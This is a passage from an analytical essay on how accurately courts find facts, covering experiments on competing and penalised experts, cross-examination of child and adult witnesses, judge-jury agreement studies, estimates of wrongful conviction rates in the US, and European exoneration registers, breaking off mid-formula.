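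In those cases the opposed expert had given up a chance to mislead people, and the students sensibly assumed that two experts who agreed were right. Both experts lied about the same problem only twice. So most of the benefit of competition came from cases where the experts agreed, which gives little reason to expect the same benefit for jurors, who hear rival experts because they disagree.

Boudreau and McCubbins then added penalties for lying. The opposed expert could gain at most $11, by changing all 11 listeners' answers from right to wrong, so a $15 penalty made honesty the better choice whatever the listeners did, but a $1 penalty often didn't. In other versions, the experimenter checked the experts' statements, either always or half the time, and silently replaced any lies with the truth. Sometimes an expert caught lying also paid $1 or $2.

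The table shows the changes in percentage points. It compares the experts' honesty with plain competition, and the students' correct answers with working alone.

| Added condition | Experts telling the truth | Students answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| $15 penalty for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| Checks half the time, no penalty | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
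| Checks half the time, $1 if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Checks every time, no penalty | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Checks every time, $1 if caught | +46 | +58 |
| Experts exchange reasons for free | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
| Experts pay $1 each time they give a reason | −5 (not significant) | +43 |

Small penalties worked about as well as large ones at keeping the experts honest. An expert who faced a 50% chance of paying $1 for lying stood to lose only 50 cents on average, yet this produced most of the gain in honesty. Perhaps people will lie in a game when there is no penalty but feel differently once the rules punish it. Such small penalties might not deter a professional witness with a large fee at stake. The experimenter also had the answer key and could identify every lie, which a court can't do.

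### What an exchange of reasons adds

The most useful result for adversarial trials comes from the versions in which the experts argued. Each expert had up to three turns to give reasons and respond to the other, choosing from a list of good and bad reasons or writing their own. The students then read a transcript. The helpful expert always told the truth and the opposed expert always lied, but the students still did far better than the control group, and better than students who had heard the experts' answers without reasons.

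The most likely explanation is that students can check the reasons given for a maths answer. Suppose the problem is to find *x* when 3*x* + 5 = 20, and the choices are 5 and 15. The honest expert says to subtract 5 and divide by 3. The liar can say to subtract 5 and stop there, but anyone who puts 15 back into the equation gets 50 instead of 20. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that reasons would make no difference unless they were clear enough for the students to verify the answer themselves.

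Many of the extra correct answers behind the 44-point gain seem to have come from students attempting problems they would otherwise have skipped. The published figures imply that a typical student got about 40% of the problems right working alone and about 84% right after reading an exchange of reasons. The first figure is worse than guessing because a blank counted as a failure. Earnings would have risen by about 44 cents per problem if all the extra correct answers had replaced wrong ones, and by 22 cents if they had all replaced blanks. They actually rose by 13 to 15 cents. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different statistical models.

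The students weren't complete novices either. Their maths scores ranged from the 27th percentile to perfect, while a juror listening to two toxicologists may know no toxicology. Boudreau and McCubbins say their study leaves open whether, and when, jurors can tell which of two competing experts is more credible.

People also have to be willing to listen. Boudreau and McCubbins describe a related experiment in which 97% of subjects chose to receive information from others when it was free, 50% when it cost a little and 4% when it cost more. Courts can at least require jurors to sit through the evidence.

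### When a second expert only adds doubt

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to keep unreliable science out of trials. If some got through, the Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to help jurors see its flaws. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing that expectation, and looks back on the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

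In one experiment, published in 2008, she and Lora Levett gave mock jurors a written trial in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read the prosecution expert's testimony convicted more often, whether or not that expert criticised the methods and whether or not the defence's research was sound. The testimony made them sceptical of both experts but did not help them spot flawed research.

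General scepticism doesn't make people more accurate. Suppose half of all expert evidence is sound, and jurors accept 60% of it whether it is sound or flawed. They are right about half of it. If an opposing expert lowers their acceptance of both kinds to 40%, they are still right about half, because they accept less flawed evidence but also reject more sound evidence. This gives a party facing sound evidence a reason to hire an expert merely to disagree with it.

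An opposing expert did help jurors in a 2015 experiment by Kovera and a colleague. The expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the other side's study and explain why they undermined its conclusion. Jurors may be able to understand a methodological problem when somebody shows it to them clearly, even if they wouldn't notice it themselves or follow a purely verbal criticism.

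Cross-examination has a similarly mixed record with expert evidence. Well-informed questions helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a study measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test gave inconsistent results. The reliability of an intelligence test is more abstract than a missing control group, which is fairly easy to explain. If every patient took the pill, nobody knows how many would have recovered without it.

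Even these results depend on the lawyer knowing what to ask. When Kovera and her colleagues showed lawyers a planned piece of expert testimony, 95% said they would try to have it excluded, whatever the quality of the research. The lawyers rarely planned to ask about design flaws, and they questioned the design of the good study as often as that of the bad ones. A layperson can't learn much about the quality of research from such challenges. Judges were no better at deciding which research to admit.

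Legal training doesn't seem to remove more general biases either. In Wojciechowski, White and colleagues' *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), judges, prosecutors, attorneys and laypeople read summaries of real cases. The order of the evidence affected all the groups, with no sign that the professionals were less susceptible.

### Credentials and jargon

If jurors can't follow an argument, they may judge it by who is making it. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed each of 54 adults from the Princeton area one of four versions of an hour-long videotaped trial. A worker claimed that chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. Both sides agreed that he had been exposed to them at work and disputed only whether they had caused his illness. One scientist testified for each side.

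The defence expert was the same every time, with excellent credentials and testimony that was hard to understand. The plaintiff's expert always gave the same facts, but his career was either impressive or modest, and he used either plain language or jargon. For example, he said that PCBs caused liver disease in animals in the plain version, and spoke of "hepatomegalocytosis" in the complex one.

| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who found for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the cancer |
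|---|---|---|
| Jargon, impressive career | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest career | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, impressive career | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest career | 83% | 70% |

An impressive career made an expert's testimony much more convincing when the testimony was hard to follow, but didn't help when it was easy to follow. With the easy testimony, the expert with the more modest career did slightly better, though that difference could be due to chance.

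The verdicts are weaker evidence than the probability estimates that credentials matter more when the language is difficult. Cooper and colleagues report that the gap between 91% and 64% is highly significant (*p* = 0.001), but the groups contained only 12 and 16 people, so the percentages correspond to about 11 and 10 votes for the plaintiff. A one-sided Fisher's exact test on those numbers gives a *p* of about 0.09.

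Relying on credentials can be reasonable. Goldman counted them among a novice's legitimate sources of evidence, and a scientist who has published 45 papers on cancer probably knows more than one who has published a few. But jargon made the distinguished expert more persuasive, which is worrying because it would give an expert with a famous employer and a weak argument a reason to be hard to understand.

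The experiment can't show how often this leads to wrong verdicts, because nobody knew whether PCBs had caused the fictional worker's cancer. It also left out cross-examination and jury discussion. Cooper and colleagues thought that discussion might help jurors notice that they were relying on the expert's CV, or might lead those who had followed the science to give in to those who were impressed by the CV.

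### Questioning that changes the witness's answers

The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". If he was right, cross-examination should make mistaken or dishonest witnesses change their accounts more readily than accurate ones.

Cross-examination may not make young children's accounts more accurate. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) arranged for five- and six-year-olds to visit a police station, where they did things such as having their fingerprints taken. The children described the visit in an interview six weeks later. Eight months after that, an interviewer questioned them in the style of a cross-examining lawyer, for example by suggesting that someone had told them what to say. Eighty-five percent of the children changed at least part of their account, and they were as likely to abandon a correct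 answer as an incorrect one. In a later study, nine- and ten-year-olds changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 40% of the right ones.

Cross-examination is more useful against deliberate coaching. In Fogliati and Bussey's experiment, *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, adults coached some children to accuse someone of wrongdoing they hadn't seen, and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. Most went along at first. Cross-examination was better than repeating the original questions at getting the children who had lied to tell the truth about the wrongdoing. But it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how many child witnesses have been coached, which a court generally doesn't know.

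Real questioning of children is often like this. *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children* cites court transcripts from five countries, including England and the United States, in which lawyers relied heavily on leading, repeated and complicated questions. Many courts now let children testify from behind a screen or by closed-circuit television, as *Disorder in the Courtroom* (2016) notes. These reforms make testifying less frightening but don't change what the lawyers ask.

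Cross-examination can make adults' testimony less accurate too. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, had people watch a film of a crime and report what they saw. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them and tried to get them to change their testimony on four points to help an imaginary client. Seventy-three percent of the witnesses gave way on at least one point, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. They changed both correct and incorrect answers.

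Cross-examination can make witnesses less accurate even when it changes a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In a 2022 online experiment, 151 people answered questions about a filmed theft, then answered a mixture of plain, negative and leading questions about the same details a few days later. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. But about 77% of their original answers were right, so they changed more right answers (724) than wrong ones (369). At those rates, this kind of questioning would improve accuracy only for witnesses who began with less than about 62% of their answers right.

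A change of story is also poor evidence that the original story was false. About two thirds of the answers that people changed had been correct the first time, so a juror who assumed that the original answer was wrong would usually be mistaken.

The wording of the questions mattered a lot. Negative questions, such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", lowered accuracy, apparently because people remembered the colour but weren't sure whether to say yes or no. Leading questions did not lower accuracy on average. In a follow-up with 352 people, witnesses were more accurate on leading questions than on plain ones, possibly because they became suspicious of any question that pushed them towards an answer. This doesn't show that leading questions are harmless in a trial, because typed questions on a screen are much less intimidating than a barrister in a courtroom.

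People who added an explanation to a yes-or-no answer were more accurate, especially on the negative questions. Lawyers seldom allow such explanations during cross-examination. In the inquisitorial trials Damaska describes, the judge starts by asking witnesses for their own account, which avoids some of this confusion.

### Does the audience learn anything?

Cross-examination could still help jurors even if it makes witnesses less accurate. Jurors also hear the original account, and they might learn something from how the witness reacts under pressure. Experiments have mostly been disappointing. In a Canadian experiment, adults tried to judge which children were telling the truth about an event. They were right 49.4% of the time after hearing ordinary questioning and 52.3% of the time after cross-examination, both close to guessing.

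Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, studied a problem that cross-examination seems well suited to expose. Witnesses who pick someone from a police line-up often learn that they chose the suspect, which makes them more confident. In an earlier experiment, 352 people watched footage of a gunman and picked an innocent person from a set of photographs. Those who heard "Good. You identified the actual suspect" became more certain and remembered having a better view of the gunman.

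Lebensfeld and Smalarz recorded accurate and mistaken witnesses, some of whom had received this kind of feedback. They showed the testimony to 128 people, with or without cross-examination. Under cross-examination, most of the witnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered. But hearing these admissions didn't make people any better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

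One possible reason is that an accurate witness can make the same admission. If the feedback made both kinds of witness sound equally certain, a juror who learns about it has reason to trust their confidence less, but still can't tell which witness is right. Jurors would need to know how confident each witness was before anyone told them they had picked the suspect, and that information may no longer exist by the trial. Recording that confidence at the line-up would help jurors more than any later questioning could.

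A 1981 experiment supports Damaska's worry that preparing witnesses can strengthen a false account. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe how a "prosecutor" warned some witnesses to a staged theft that the other side would try to discredit them in cross-examination, and told them to rehearse their answers. Mistaken witnesses who had received this warning were more confident under cross-examination than those who hadn't.

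### When laypeople side with the truth

Laypeople did best in these experiments when lying carried a penalty or when they could check part of an argument themselves. Just hearing both sides helped much less. An opponent helped when they could point out a specific mistake in a way the audience understood, as with the maths problems, the missing control group and the visual demonstration.

The two engineers in the cyclist case show what this might require. Suppose they agree that the car left 20 metres of skid marks, but the family's engineer says it was doing 37 mph and the driver's engineer says 28. A juror has no way to choose between those numbers. Questioning then reveals that both engineers used the same formula, and that nearly all the difference comes from how slippery they assumed the road was. The driver's engineer assumed wet tarmac and the family's assumed dry. The jurors can now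 settle the dispute by finding out whether it had rained.

If the engineers instead disagree about how a particular braking system affects skid marks, there may be no question the jurors can answer for themselves. They would then have to judge the engineers by their credentials and manner, and the more impressive witness could easily be wrong. The experiments don't show how often real disputes between experts depend on something a layperson can check.

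## How often judges and juries reach the right verdict

Researchers cannot check verdicts in real trials against a known correct answer, so they estimate accuracy indirectly. They compare a jury's verdict with the one the trial judge would have given, or count the convictions that later turn out to be wrong. The main studies are American, so they describe adversarial trials.

### Asking the judge

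In the 1950s, the legal scholar Harry Kalven and the sociologist Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the cases their juries were hearing. The resulting book, *The American Jury* (1966), covers 3,576 criminal trials before 555 judges. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Maricopa County (which includes Phoenix), the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges in the newer study were supposed to record their own verdict before the jury returned, so that the jury's decision couldn't influence them.

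The table leaves out hung juries, which couldn't reach a verdict. That leaves 290 trials in the newer study.

| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Total agreement | 80% | 77% |

Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed at much the same rate, 79%, in personal injury suits. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, juries in those suits were no more inclined than judges to favour the plaintiff.

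When judges and juries disagree in criminal cases, the judge is usually the one who would convict. In the newer study, judges would have convicted 51 defendants whom juries acquitted, and acquitted only 16 whom juries convicted. Judges and juries agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County, but in only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. In Maricopa County the juries were slightly harsher than the judges, though there were only nine disagreements.

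Confused jurors don't seem to be the main reason for the disagreements. Judges and juries agreed in 78% of the cases that judges considered legally simple and 72% of those they considered complex, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 29 cases were in the complex group, so the test would miss a moderate effect.

The strength of the evidence mattered more. When the judge rated the evidence as middling, only the judge would have convicted in 35 cases, and only the jury convicted in 10. When the judge rated it as weak, there were no cases in which only the judge would have convicted and five in which only the jury did. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that juries generally need stronger evidence to convict than judges do. The standards people stated in a 1971 survey would have suggested the opposite, since judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at a probability of 89%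 and jurors put it at 79%.

Kalven and Zeisel's further explanation, as *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) describes it, is that when the evidence is close, jurors feel free to act on values the law requires them to ignore, such as sympathy for the defendant.

Some of the gap may come from the method. A judge's answers on a questionnaire don't affect the defendant, so the judge, like a mock juror, may convict more readily than in a real trial. In the newer study, judges gave no verdict of their own in 79 cases. If they skipped the cases they found hardest, the true rate of agreement is lower than 77%.

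### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that judges and juries are equally accurate and make their errors independently. If each is right with probability *p*, both are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². With only two possible verdicts, these are the only ways to agree, so an agreement rate of 80% means that

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.8$$

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.8 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.89$$

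The equation has a second solution, 0.11, in which judges and juries mostly agree on the wrong verdict. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so the calculation assumes that courts do better than chance.

The assumption of independent errors is much harder to defend. The judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and a confident eyewitness who picks the wrong man may fool them both. If they agree in 80 of 100 trials, exactly one of them is wrong in each of the other 20. If they are also equally accurate, each makes 10 of those errors, plus any errors they share. Independence implies only about one shared error, so each would be right 89% of the time. With five shared errors, the accuracy would be 85%, and with ten it would be 80%. The agreement rate is 80% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which of them is true.

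Shared errors are also likely because some cases are harder than others. In a subset of the 1950s trials, judges and juries agreed in 91% of the cases the judge called clear and 59% of those the judge called close. Suppose half of all cases are easy, with judge and jury each right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 75% of the time. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they will agree about 80% of the time, and the formula will give an accuracy of 89%, when their true accuracy is 87%.

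In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) estimates that juries reached the right verdict in at most 89% of the 1950s trials and 87% of the newer ones. These upper limits hold only if judges are at least as accurate as juries and their errors are either unrelated or tend to occur in the same cases. For the newer trials, the jury figure would fall to 82% if judges were ten percentage points more accurate than juries, and rise to 92% if they were ten points less accurate.

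Spencer also points out that judges and juries would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated, because both usually convict. Given how often each convicts, they would agree in 62% of cases by chance, so the observed agreement of 77% to 80% is only 15 to 18 percentage points above chance.

### Estimating each kind of error

Spencer used judges' and jurors' ratings of the strength of the evidence to estimate false convictions and false acquittals separately. He assumed that the defendants fall into two hidden groups, guilty and not guilty, and used a statistical model to find the groups that best explain the pattern of verdicts and ratings. The table shows his preferred estimates, converted to errors per 100 defendants and rounded to whole numbers.

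| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted, out of 28 who were not guilty | 7 | 10 |
| Acquitted, out of 72 who were guilty | 10 | 1 |
| Total errors | 17 | 12 |

By these estimates, juries convict a quarter of the innocent defendants they try, and about 10% of the people they convict are innocent.

Among American lawyers, some critics of juries took the figures as a reason to abolish juries, while some supporters objected to a statistician deciding which verdicts were right. A lawyers' blog, Bennett & Bennett (2007), answered both. The 87% estimate relies on an assumption about how accurate judges are, so it can't show that judges would do better. The method also doesn't label any particular verdict as right or wrong, since it needs only the overall rate of agreement.

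The false-conviction estimates have more serious weaknesses, most of which Spencer acknowledged. The trials weren't a random sample, and the researchers had picked Los Angeles and Washington because of concerns about hung juries there. The model doesn't account for strong but misleading evidence that convinces both judge and jury. Its "not guilty" group may also include guilty people against whom the evidence was weak. Spencer rejected other versions of the model because they fitted the data less well or less reliably. Their estimates of the share of innocent defendants convicted by juries ranged from 6% to 69%. He called the estimates from his chosen version "no basis for action other than future studies".

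### Are judges more accurate than juries?

In each of the 67 cases in the newer study where the judge and jury disagreed, one of them was factually wrong, but nobody knows which. In Spencer's preferred model, judges are about five percentage points more accurate than juries, with a standard error of five points, so the data are compatible with no difference. Even if judges are more accurate, better judgement may not be the reason, because judges sometimes know things about a defendant that the jury never hears.

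Judges could also be more accurate than juries and still do more harm, if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Suppose 40 of the 51 defendants whom only the judge would have convicted were guilty. The judges would have convicted 11 innocent people, which is 110 units of harm, while the juries would have acquitted 40 guilty ones, which is 40 units. The judges' extra convictions would do less harm than the juries' acquittals only if at least 47 of the 51 were guilty.

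These studies also provide little evidence about inquisitorial judges. The American judges watched an adversarial trial, much as the jurors did, so the studies compare judges with jurors under the same procedure.

### Counting proven mistakes

In an exoneration, the authorities clear a convicted person after looking at new evidence. A register kept by three American universities lists 3,797 exonerations since 1989, more than a third of them in murder cases, according to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*. The National Registry of Exonerations' *April 2025 newsletter* (2025) reports 147 exonerations in 2024, of people who had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison.

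By 6 April 2026 the register had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025. According to Smith Forensic (2026), a blog that quotes the register's annual report, this is the lowest total in any annual report since the one for 2013, which counted 87. The 2025 total will rise as more cases come to light. A fall in exonerations wouldn't show that courts were making fewer mistakes, because the average exonerated prisoner has spent years in prison and the count depends on how many old convictions somebody reinvestigates.

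Dividing known exonerations by convictions greatly underestimates the rate of wrongful convictions. In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia of the U.S. Supreme Court cited an error rate of 0.027% for American criminal convictions. That calculation divided known exonerations, almost all from a small subset of murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary, drug possession and tax evasion. It also counted every undiscovered wrongful conviction as correct.

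Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied death sentences because they wanted a group of cases in which most mistakes come to light. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences, but they accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly.

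Counting exonerations underestimates how many innocent people are sentenced to death. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and legal proceedings begun by the end of 2004 exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%. Many of the others had been sentenced recently, and it took about ten years on average to clear an innocent prisoner. More than a third had been resentenced to prison, usually for life. Once they no longer faced execution, most of the scrutiny of their cases ended, and their rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth of what it had been.

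Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a trial before its end. The method calculates the chance of an event in each period among the people still under observation, then combines those chances. Suppose a state sentences 1,000 people to death. It exonerates 20 of them in the first decade and moves 480 others to ordinary prisons at the end of that decade. In the second decade, it exonerates 10 of the remaining 500. The simple count is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. But prisoners who stay on death row have a 2% chance of exoneration in each decade, so their chance over both decades is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4%.

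This method, applied to the real data, gives a 4.1% chance of exoneration (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%) for someone who stays under threat of execution for 21.4 years. Gross and colleagues treat 4.1% as a conservative estimate of the share of people sentenced to death who are innocent.

The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which is probably wrong in two ways. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent, because courts review a case most closely as the execution approaches. Prisoners whose sentences were reduced were probably more likely to be innocent, because doubts about guilt make judges and governors more willing to spare someone. If no executed prisoner would ever have been exonerated, and prisoners with reduced sentences had twice the average chance of exoneration, the estimate becomes 4.4%.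 If prisoners with reduced sentences had only the average chance, the same calculation gives about 3.3%. So whether 4.1% is a conservative estimate depends partly on how often officials spare people because they may be innocent.

Misclassified cases affect the estimate less. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%. It would rise if some innocent prisoners had spent more than two decades on death row without being exonerated.

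The figure doesn't apply to other crimes. After a killing, the authorities may pursue a weak case that they would drop if the crime were a burglary. The figure may not apply to other murders either. Jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment over death, so Gross and colleagues infer that people convicted of capital murder but never sentenced to death are more often innocent than those sentenced to death.

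### Retesting old evidence in Virginia

Exonerations usually begin with someone claiming to be innocent, but researchers in Virginia could check convictions whether or not anyone had made that claim. In the 1970s and 1980s, a laboratory scientist named Mary Jane Burton and the colleagues she trained attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. The state destroyed almost all its other forensic evidence from those years, but these samples survived by chance in the files, and laboratories could later test them for DNA.

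The first analysis, *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012), covered 715 convictions for murder or sexual assault between 1973 and 1987. Its estimates of the wrongful conviction rate for sexual assault were 8% and 15%, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *What Percent of Convictions Are Mistaken* (2012). The researchers relied mainly on laboratory files, which often contained little information about the rest of the case.

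Court records can change what a DNA result means. In one rape case, the DNA wasn't the convicted man's, which at first seemed to support his innocence. Court records then showed that a co-defendant had testified that they both took part, that the man had confessed to attempted rape, and that a urologist had said he might have been impotent at the time. His DNA could therefore plausibly have been absent even if he was guilty.

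Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, sought records from 56 courthouses and decided that 14 results were too weak to support exoneration, as they had first seemed to. They also added five earlier exonerations from the same laboratory's files. Of the 430 convictions involving sexual assault, 231 had usable DNA results, and 29 of those (12.6%) supported the convicted person's innocence. The rate was 11.6% after adjusting for differences between the cases with usable results and those without.

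Walsh and colleagues call this an upper bound, because some of the 29 people may have been guilty. But the bound doesn't cover every kind of wrongful conviction. If the accused admitted having sex and said it was consensual, finding his DNA doesn't show whether the jury was right to disbelieve him.

The rate also comes from a particular time and type of crime. Virginia's courts reached these verdicts before DNA testing could identify the source of a sample, and testing today would clear some of the same suspects before trial. Walsh and colleagues cautiously suggest that the result may extend to other states, since Virginia's rate of dismissing felony cases wasn't significantly different. This is weak support, because courts with the same dismissal rate can convict innocent people at different rates.

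### The acquittals nobody checks

Nothing comparable exists for false acquittals. The Virginia project retested only convictions. American prosecutors generally can't retry someone after an acquittal, so they have little reason to reinvestigate, and a guilty person who was acquitted has good reason to keep quiet. Researchers mainly estimate false acquittals from disagreements between judges and juries, as Spencer did, and these estimates are uncertain.

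Even a perfect count of false convictions isn't enough to work out how accurate courts are without knowing how many acquitted defendants were guilty. Suppose 1,000 defendants stand trial and juries convict 800, of whom 4% (32 people) are innocent. If 150 of the 200 acquitted defendants are innocent, the juries have made 82 errors and are right 92% of the time. If only 50 of them are innocent, the juries have made 182 errors and are right 82% of the time. In both cases 4% of convictions are false, but an innocent defendant's risk of being convicted is 18% in the first and 39% in the second.

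### Convictions without a trial

About 95% of felony convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, according to Gross and colleagues. The parties usually negotiate these pleas, and the court hearing is routine, with no evidence presented. Few of these convictions receive later review. Of every 1,000 felony convictions, about 50 follow a trial. If 10% of those were wrong, that would be 5 mistakes, and the error rate among the 950 or so guilty pleas would still be unknown.

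Accuracy at trial is a poor guide to accuracy in pleas, because the two groups of cases differ. Prosecutors rarely take weak cases to trial, and defendants facing overwhelming evidence often plead guilty. Lawyers' expectations also affect which cases go to trial. Eisenberg and colleagues note that if Bronx juries are known for acquitting, both sides will take that into account when deciding which cases to settle.

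Innocent people sometimes plead guilty. In one of the Virginia cases, the DNA evidence called into question the conviction of a man who had pleaded guilty to statutory rape. He had at first denied any contact with the victim, and she had been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up. According to Smith Forensic, defendants in drug cases may plead guilty before a laboratory has analysed the supposed drugs.

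Pleading guilty can be a reasonable choice for an innocent person who isn't confident that a trial would clear him. Suppose he faces ten years in prison if convicted, thinks a jury would convict him 40% of the time, and is offered one year if he pleads guilty. Going to trial would mean an average of four years in prison, so he may take the offer. If he thought the jury would convict him only 5% of the time, the average would be six months, giving him good reason to refuse. More accurate trials could therefore prevent some false guilty pleas, but only if innocent defendants know trials are accurate and are able to wait for one.

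## Wrongful convictions and procedural reform across countries

The American studies cover only adversarial trials. Researchers have studied real inquisitorial courts by collecting cases of wrongful conviction from continental Europe, and by looking at what changes when a country gives up inquisitorial procedure, as most of Latin America has done since 1991.

### Wrongful convictions in Europe

German research goes back decades but has produced few numbers. The legal scholar Karl Peters studied wrongful convictions from 1951 to 1964, and according to *Wrongful Convictions in Germany* (2016), nobody had done such extensive research since. German courts were receiving about 2,000 petitions a year to reopen cases, and no data existed on how many succeeded. In *Imprisoned But Innocent*, Leuschner, Dessecker and Rettenberger (2020) gathered all accessible cases since 1990 in which someone who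 had served a prison sentence won a retrial. They found 31 people in 29 cases. The largest group of cases involved false allegations, and a few involved mistaken eyewitnesses or false confessions. Some of the 31 were not guilty by reason of insanity, so they may have committed the acts they were charged with.

The European Registry of Exonerations (EUREX) covers more countries. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes its first 144 cases, from 20 countries. In each, a court convicted someone in 1970 or later, and the authorities cleared that person after the conviction had become final. More than half of the convictions were for murder, attempted murder or manslaughter. Clearing someone took nearly 12 years on average. In 39 of the 130 cases that the researchers could classify, no crime had happened.

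The table shows how often researchers identified each problem in the EUREX cases, in the 15 Dutch cases among them, and in the American register. The Dutch and American figures come from *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*. A case can have more than one problem.

| | EUREX | Netherlands only | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confession | 35% | 47% | 13% |
| False accusation or perjury | 33% | 27% | 65% |
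| False or misleading forensic evidence | 25% | 33% | 29% |
| Mistaken eyewitness identification | 24% | 7% | 27% |
| Official misconduct | 17% | 0% | 62% |

The figures are too weak to show that inquisitorial courts are too ready to believe confessions or that adversarial courts are too ready to believe liars. EUREX's founders all specialise in false confessions, so they may have come across more of those cases, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. Most European courts keep their files closed, so the researchers rely on newspapers, podcasts and published judgments, which often omit police misconduct. EUREX also isn't purely inquisitorial, because it includes Ireland, which has adversarial trials, and Italy, which adopted a largely adversarial code in 1989.

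Even a complete list of problems wouldn't show what caused the errors. De Beuf and Otgaar (2026) point out in *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium* that finding the causes requires comparing wrongful convictions with correct ones, or with cases in which courts cleared innocent defendants. For example, if 35% of a country's wrongful convictions involved a confession, but 60% of its correct ones did, a confession would be a sign, though an unreliable one, that the court had convicted the right person.

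In the Dutch Schiedam Park murder case, police questioned a suspect coercively until he falsely confessed, and the investigation then focused on him. Several panels of professional judges heard the case, and all of them convicted him. He spent four years in prison before the real killer confessed and DNA from the scene confirmed it. The case fits Damaska's worry about judges who start from a file, but American courts also accepted false confessions in 482 of the recorded exonerations.

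### Why the counts can't be ranked

The American register lists 3,797 exonerations, or about 11 per million people. EUREX lists 15 Dutch cases, or 0.8 per million, which makes the American rate 13 times the Dutch rate.

Different ways of counting can produce a gap that large within one country. EUREX has 11 Spanish cases. Spain's judicial council, which began documenting judicial errors in 2010, had recognised 34 by 2024. In *Wrongful convictions in Spain* (2025), Sánchez, Blanco-Velasco and colleagues searched Supreme Court judgments from 1996 to 2022 and found 243 successful appeals by people claiming innocence, 22 times the EUREX figure. Most involved crimes against public safety or property, which get less press coverage than murders. Some of these appellants may have been guilty, because the court can overturn an unjust conviction without deciding whether the person is innocent.

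De Beuf and Otgaar searched Belgium's official gazette and old newspapers and found 28 exonerations between 1830 and 1963. EUREX lists no Belgian cases, and some Belgian lawyers and journalists have argued that the country has no wrongful convictions. EUREX's total keeps rising as researchers search more thoroughly. It listed 113 people in December 2023, according to NL Times' *113 innocents wrongly convicted in Europe, totaling over 800 years in jail* (2023), and 139 exonerations in November 2025.

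The mix of cases also differs. Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2012 Swiss study in which 67% of reopened cases involved penal orders, a summary procedure for offences carrying at most six months in prison. A register that relies on press coverage would miss most of these. A single scandal can inflate a total. Of the 420 wrongful convictions recorded in England and Wales, 97 come from the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software made it look as if branch managers had stolen money.

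Rules on appeal affect exoneration counts more directly. A Dutch defendant can have the whole case heard again by three new judges. If they acquit him, EUREX leaves him out because his conviction never became final. American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules. Of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA in the United States, only 28 had won any relief on appeal. A mistake that a Dutch court would correct within months can therefore stand in the United States until the defendant is exonerated and added to the count.

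Once a conviction is final, an innocent person probably has more people looking into the case in the United States than in the Netherlands. The Dutch Supreme Court reopens a case only if there is evidence that the earlier judges didn't have. A Dutch university project in which students reinvestigate doubtful convictions has examined about 60 cases, two of which ended in acquittal. The United States has more than 60 innocence organisations, and about 110 units in prosecutors' offices that review old convictions. Those units have contributed to more than 600 exonerations in the past decade.

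The number of recorded exonerations, *E*, therefore depends on four things:

$$E = N \times e \times (1-a) \times d$$

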